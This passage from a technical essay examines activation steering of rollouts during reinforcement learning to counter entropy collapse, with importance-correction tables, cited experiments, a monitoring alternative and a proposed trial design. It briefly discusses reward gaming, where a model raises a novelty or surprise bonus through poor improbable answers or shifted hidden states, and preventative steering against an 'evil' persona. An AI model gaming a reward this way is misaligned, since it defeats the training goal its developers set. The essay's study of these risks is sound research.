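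An example with one-token answers shows what happens without the correction. Suppose steering flattens the usual distribution over A, B and C, and the three tokens earn a reward 80%, 60% and 0% of the time. The last three columns give the average change in each logit under the ordinary policy gradient, as a multiple of the step size:

| Token | p | q | w | Change with correction | Change without correction | Change with w capped at 1 |
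|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.40 | +0.084 | +0.110 | +0.071 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | −0.016 | +0.006 | −0.007 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | −0.068 | −0.116 | −0.064 |

The unsteered model earns a reward 68% of the time. B earns one only 60% of the time, so its logit should fall. Steering makes the model sample C more often, which lowers the average to 58% and puts B above it. Without the correction, training therefore raises B's logit.

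Longer answers are harder to correct because the exact ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, which can become extremely small or large. If every token in a 200-token answer had a ratio of 0.95, the product would be about 0.00004, and the answer would have almost no influence. Correcting each token separately avoids this, but it ignores how steering changed the text before and after that token. Capping the ratio prevents a few tokens from dominating but adds some bias, as the last column shows.

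The correction also limits what steering can do for entropy, because an exact correction makes the average update the same as it would be without steering. Any benefit has to come from finding useful answers more often. Suppose the unsteered model gives a correct solution 1% of the time and steering raises this to 10%. The chance that a group of eight answers contains at least one correct solution then rises from 8% to 57%. The correction gives each of these solutions a weight of only 0.1, but many more groups contain one to learn from.

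Without the correction, steered rollouts would affect entropy the way SCOPE-RL's high-temperature answers do, so correct ones would tend to raise it and incorrect ones to lower it. If a group has two unsteered answers, each with a 50% chance of being correct, and six steered answers, each with a 30% chance, the average advantage is +0.15 for the unsteered answers and −0.05 for the steered ones. Training would then tend to push the model away from the steered answers, which could lower its entropy.

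### Experiments with steered rollouts

Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to this design, in *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*. They steered along differences between correct and incorrect answers, not along surprise. For each problem that had both, they paired correct answers with incorrect ones and subtracted the incorrect answer's average hidden state from the correct answer's. They grouped these differences into three clusters and averaged each cluster to get a direction. They kept updating the directions from new rollouts during training.

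Each group of eight rollouts had two without steering and two for each direction. Zeng and colleagues corrected each token with a capped importance ratio and turned steering off for evaluation. Their controls used the same procedure with different directions. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
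| GRPO | 25.5% | 42.5% |
| One random direction at a time | 26.7% | 41.6% |
| Three random directions | 27.8% | 45.6% |
| Correct and incorrect labels shuffled | 27.6% | 44.5% |
| Directions reversed | 27.9% | 45.2% |
| Directions from correct and incorrect answers | 30.3% | 48.9% |

The method improved accuracy by 4.9 points over GRPO. But random directions, and even directions pointing towards incorrect answers, produced about half of that gain. Spreading rollouts over several perturbations may help regardless of what the directions represent. Researchers who compared surprise steering only with ordinary GRPO could therefore wrongly attribute the improvement to surprise.

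Steering helped mainly when it was used during training. Steering the finished GRPO model raised its accuracy by only 0.3 points. The gain from training with steered rollouts was smaller for the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, from 49.0% to 50.8%. Each training step took only 1% to 7% longer in the two models for which the researchers measured it.

In *VSPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used steered rollouts to teach a model a style of answering. To get a vector for expert-level explanations, for example, they had a stronger model rewrite answers in expert and elementary styles and compared the hidden states. They then sampled each group of rollouts at several steering strengths, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3, and added a reward proportional to the strength. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, the method raised the score for expert style from 26.3 to 64.3, while GRPO with a direct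 reward for the style reached 30.6.

The ratio in the published objective compares the new and old models without the steering vector, so it does not correct for steered sampling. This matters less for Zhang and colleagues because they want the unsteered model to imitate its steered answers. They still warn that a large difference between the steered and unsteered distributions could cause off-policy problems. If the vector represented surprise, rewarding stronger steering would resemble an entropy bonus and could encourage unpredictable text whether or not it was useful.

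*Entropy Regularizing Activation* (Kang, Liao et al., 2025) deliberately creates a mismatch between sampling and learning by sampling normally but changing the logits during the update. If an answer with a positive advantage has too little entropy at its most uncertain tokens, the method multiplies the answer's logits by a number above 1. The update then treats the model as more confident than it was when it wrote the answer.

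With a multiplier of 2, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. If every sample has an advantage of 1, the average logit changes are the step size times the differences between the original probabilities and these, which are about −0.21, +0.13 and +0.08. The most likely token becomes less likely and the others more likely, so entropy rises. Kang and colleagues apply the change only to positive advantages, because negative ones would reverse its effect. They report relative gains over GRPO of 9.0% on AIME 2024 and 37.4% on AIME 2025 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their method needs no access to hidden states, which makes it a demanding baseline for surprise steering.

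### Steering throughout training

Developers could avoid the mismatch by applying the vector during both sampling and updates. The same steered model would then write the answers and learn from them, so the importance ratio would be 1 at the first update. But training would optimise the steered model, while users would get the model without the vector.

Training may cancel out the steering vector. Suppose a model's hidden states have a component of 1 along the surprise direction, and this value earns the highest reward. If steering adds 0.5, training can bring the total back to 1 by reducing the model's own component to 0.5. When developers then remove the vector, the model behaves as if its input were less surprising than before training. Steering towards high surprise could therefore leave the final model with lower entropy.

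Researchers already exploit this effect in supervised fine-tuning. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average hidden states when it shows a trait and when it shows the opposite. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards, which they call preventative steering. As *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) explains, the vector already supplies the trait, so training pushes the weights less toward producing it.

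*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) examined how this works by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers. The model's score for an "evil" persona rose to about 92 out of 100 after ordinary fine-tuning, but reached only 33 when the evil vector was added at layer 20 during training. Early in training, adding the vector reversed the part of the gradient that otherwise pushed the hidden states towards the evil persona. When the vector was removed after training, the model's hidden states lay further from the evil direction than those of the original model.

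The gradient also opposed a random vector of the same length, though that vector barely protected against the trait. It would probably oppose a surprise vector in the same way. But Grant and colleagues found that this opposing part of the gradient explains only some of the protection. When they removed it in a shorter training run, the evil score rose from 24 to 43, still far below the 90 without any protection.

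Reinforcement learning could behave differently, because the model does not have to reproduce a fixed set of answers. If reward and clipping still push entropy down, training may gradually remove the variety that steering adds. For example, if the vector adds 0.2 nats of entropy and the steered model settles at 0.3, removing the vector might leave only 0.1. Steering towards low surprise might have the opposite long-term effect, but it would reduce exploration during training.

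The model could also come to depend on the vector. It might learn to check its work only when its hidden states indicate high surprise, and stop once the vector is removed. Fine-tuning can tie behaviour to the training context. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, most of the evil behaviour that remained after preventative steering disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one used in training. Developers could reduce dependence by gradually weakening the vector or applying it to only some prompts, but they would still need to test the model without the vector throughout training.

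Strong steering can also prevent useful learning. Grant and colleagues trained the model on malicious answers written in capital letters, to see whether it could learn to write in capitals without learning to be malicious. It wrote in capitals 99% of the time without steering, but only 51% of the time with steering at the usual strength. Preventative steering may also affect a model's refusal of harmful requests, which earlier work had not tested, according to *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026).

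### Monitoring without steering

Developers could instead record the surprise signal without steering the model. At each checkpoint, they would run the model on a fixed set of passages, some written by the model before training and some by others. They would recompute the surprise centroids, estimate surprise from the hidden states, and compare the estimates with the exact values from the output probabilities.

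Calculating the exact surprise of each token takes very little computation, so the hidden signal is useful only if it provides other information. For instance, the exact surprise on a passage might stay at 0.1 nats while the hidden states become more like those that used to accompany 0.02 nats. If such changes regularly came before a drop in entropy, developers could use them as an early warning and respond with an ordinary method, such as raising the sampling temperature. No one appears to have tested whether the changes do come before the drop.

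Several methods reward exploration by reading hidden states without steering them. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) gives a bonus to answers whose hidden states differ from those of other answers. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adapts this method. It averages the last layer's hidden states over each answer, compresses the result to 256 numbers, and measures how much that answer would influence a linear model fitted to all the answers. An unusual answer has more influence, so it gets a larger bonus.

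*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) measures novelty by prediction error. Small networks learn to predict the outputs of fixed random networks that take the language model's hidden states as input. The small networks make larger errors on hidden states unlike those they were trained on, and these errors determine the bonus.

*CDE* (2025) uses surprise as a reward, but calculates it from output probabilities. It gives a bonus to answers that the model considers unlikely and caps the bonus relative to the ordinary reward. Without a cap, the model could increase its reward by writing improbable but poor answers. If the reward were based on the internal surprise signal, training could also change the hidden states to raise the signal without making the answers more varied. Training does not directly reward such changes when the signal only triggers a warning.

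### Dangers of surprise steering

Too much steering produces incoherent text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) recommends first finding the strength at which output clearly degenerates, for example when it concentrates on a few tokens or no longer depends on the prompt. Researchers can then search below that limit for a strength that has the desired effect without making text prediction much worse.

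A fixed steering strength may still be too high for some tokens. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) tries several strengths and picks the largest that keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unsteered prediction below a threshold. In the example with A, B and C, this divergence is 0.085 nats, so a threshold of 0.05 would require weaker steering. Such a limit would also tend to keep importance ratios closer to 1.

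Researchers may also steer along the wrong direction. The surprise directions appear to differ between a model's own text and other text, and steered rollouts fall somewhere between the two. The model writes them, but steering may make them unusually surprising to the unsteered model. A vector from ordinary rollouts might therefore become less suitable as the steered text departs from what the model would normally write.

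How well a steering vector works can depend heavily on where it comes from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares vectors built from different texts and positions but applied in the same way. The most effective ones came from points where the model was about to produce the desired behaviour, not from text that already contained it. Surprise centroids group hidden states by the token the model has just read, so they may not be the best vectors for making its next choices more varied.

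Evidence on how far directions move during training is mixed. A fixed vector for expert style stayed effective throughout Zhang and colleagues' training, and its effect grew. Zeng and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.67 between successive versions of their directions, compared with 0.02 for random ones. Successive versions were therefore clearly related but not identical, though estimation noise could explain some of the difference. Surprise directions may become harder to measure as entropy collapses, because the model's own text then contains few surprising tokens for calculating the high-surprise centroids.

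Higher entropy may not lead to better exploration. *QeRL* (2025) reports that storing a model's weights at very low precision adds noise that raises sampling entropy, and credits this with encouraging exploration. But the noise stays the same throughout training, so it cannot adapt when more or less exploration would help. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) also perturbs the weights and finds that its methods consistently produce fewer malformed and incorrect rollouts than GRPO. Methods that raised token-level entropy without any particular direction mostly produced bad rollouts. KL-Cov, an objective-level method, produced more malformed rollouts than GRPO.

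Surprise steering could have the same problem, since a model that treats any continuation as likely may write nonsense. *ExTra* (2026) avoids rewarding useless variety by giving its novelty bonus only to correct answers. A trial of surprise steering could likewise measure variety by counting distinct methods only among correct solutions.

### A fair trial

Researchers should first confirm that surprise steering works in the model they intend to train. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a reasonable choice because it belongs to the family in which Asvin G. and Lindsey found the effect and is small enough for repeated training runs. There is little reason to continue unless steering changes entropy in the middle of mathematical solutions, not only at the start of chat replies, and does so more than random vectors of equal length.

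The comparison also needs a strong baseline. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning*, propose one candidate, UEC-RL. When every initial answer to a problem is wrong, it samples more answers at a higher temperature and keeps the successful ones. It later trains on successful answers again, which stops entropy from rising too far. The researchers report average scores on seven text benchmarks:

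| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.3 | 45.2 |
| DAPO | 51.8 | 45.3 |
| KL-Cov | 51.9 | 45.4 |
| UEC-RL | 53.6 | 46.6 |

UEC-RL changes sampling as well as the updates, so the trial should also include a method that changes only the objective, such as KL-Cov or Kang and colleagues' method. Clip-Higher would be suitable only if the program made several updates per batch. Researchers should try the same number of settings for each method and choose among them using problems that are not in the final test.

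The main trial would train copies of the same model in six ways:

| Training | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | Shows what happens without protection |
| Tuned objective-level method | Shows whether steering beats a simpler remedy |
| Steering rollouts towards high surprise | Tests the proposed method |
| Steering rollouts along random directions | Shows whether surprise matters |
| Higher sampling temperature | Shows whether steering does more than flatten predictions |
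| Tuned method with surprise steering | Shows whether the two complement each other |

All four groups with altered sampling should use the same importance correction and the same mix of altered and unaltered rollouts. The random vectors should change the model's predictions as much as the surprise vector does, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, because vectors of equal length can have very different effects. Researchers should set the higher temperature so that its rollouts have the same average entropy as the surprise-steered ones. They should also recalculate the surprise directions at fixed intervals and give every group the same computing budget, counting both this recalculation and any extra rollouts.

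Published differences between methods are often only one or two points, so a single run of each would not reliably distinguish them. If scores varied between runs of the same method with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, researchers would need about nine runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. They could reduce the computation needed by testing all six methods on a smaller model and repeating only the most informative comparisons on the larger one.

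Researchers should run every evaluation without steering. The main outcome could be pass@64 on new problems, provided pass@1 does not fall. Researchers should also count malformed answers and distinct correct methods, and measure calibration and refusals of harmful requests. To see whether training has changed the model's own predictions, they should measure entropy on new rollouts and on a fixed set of texts. They should decide in advance when to stop a run, because *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* reports that a sharp rise in entropy can accompany a collapse in rewards.

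If random directions worked as well as the surprise vector, the benefit would come from perturbing the model rather than from surprise. Developers could avoid reading hidden states if a higher temperature worked as well. Surprise steering would be worth its extra complexity only if it beat the tuned baseline or improved on it when combined with it. Testing steering throughout training would make sense only after such a result. Researchers could then steer one group towards high surprise and another towards low, remove the vector, and compare how much useful variety remains in each.
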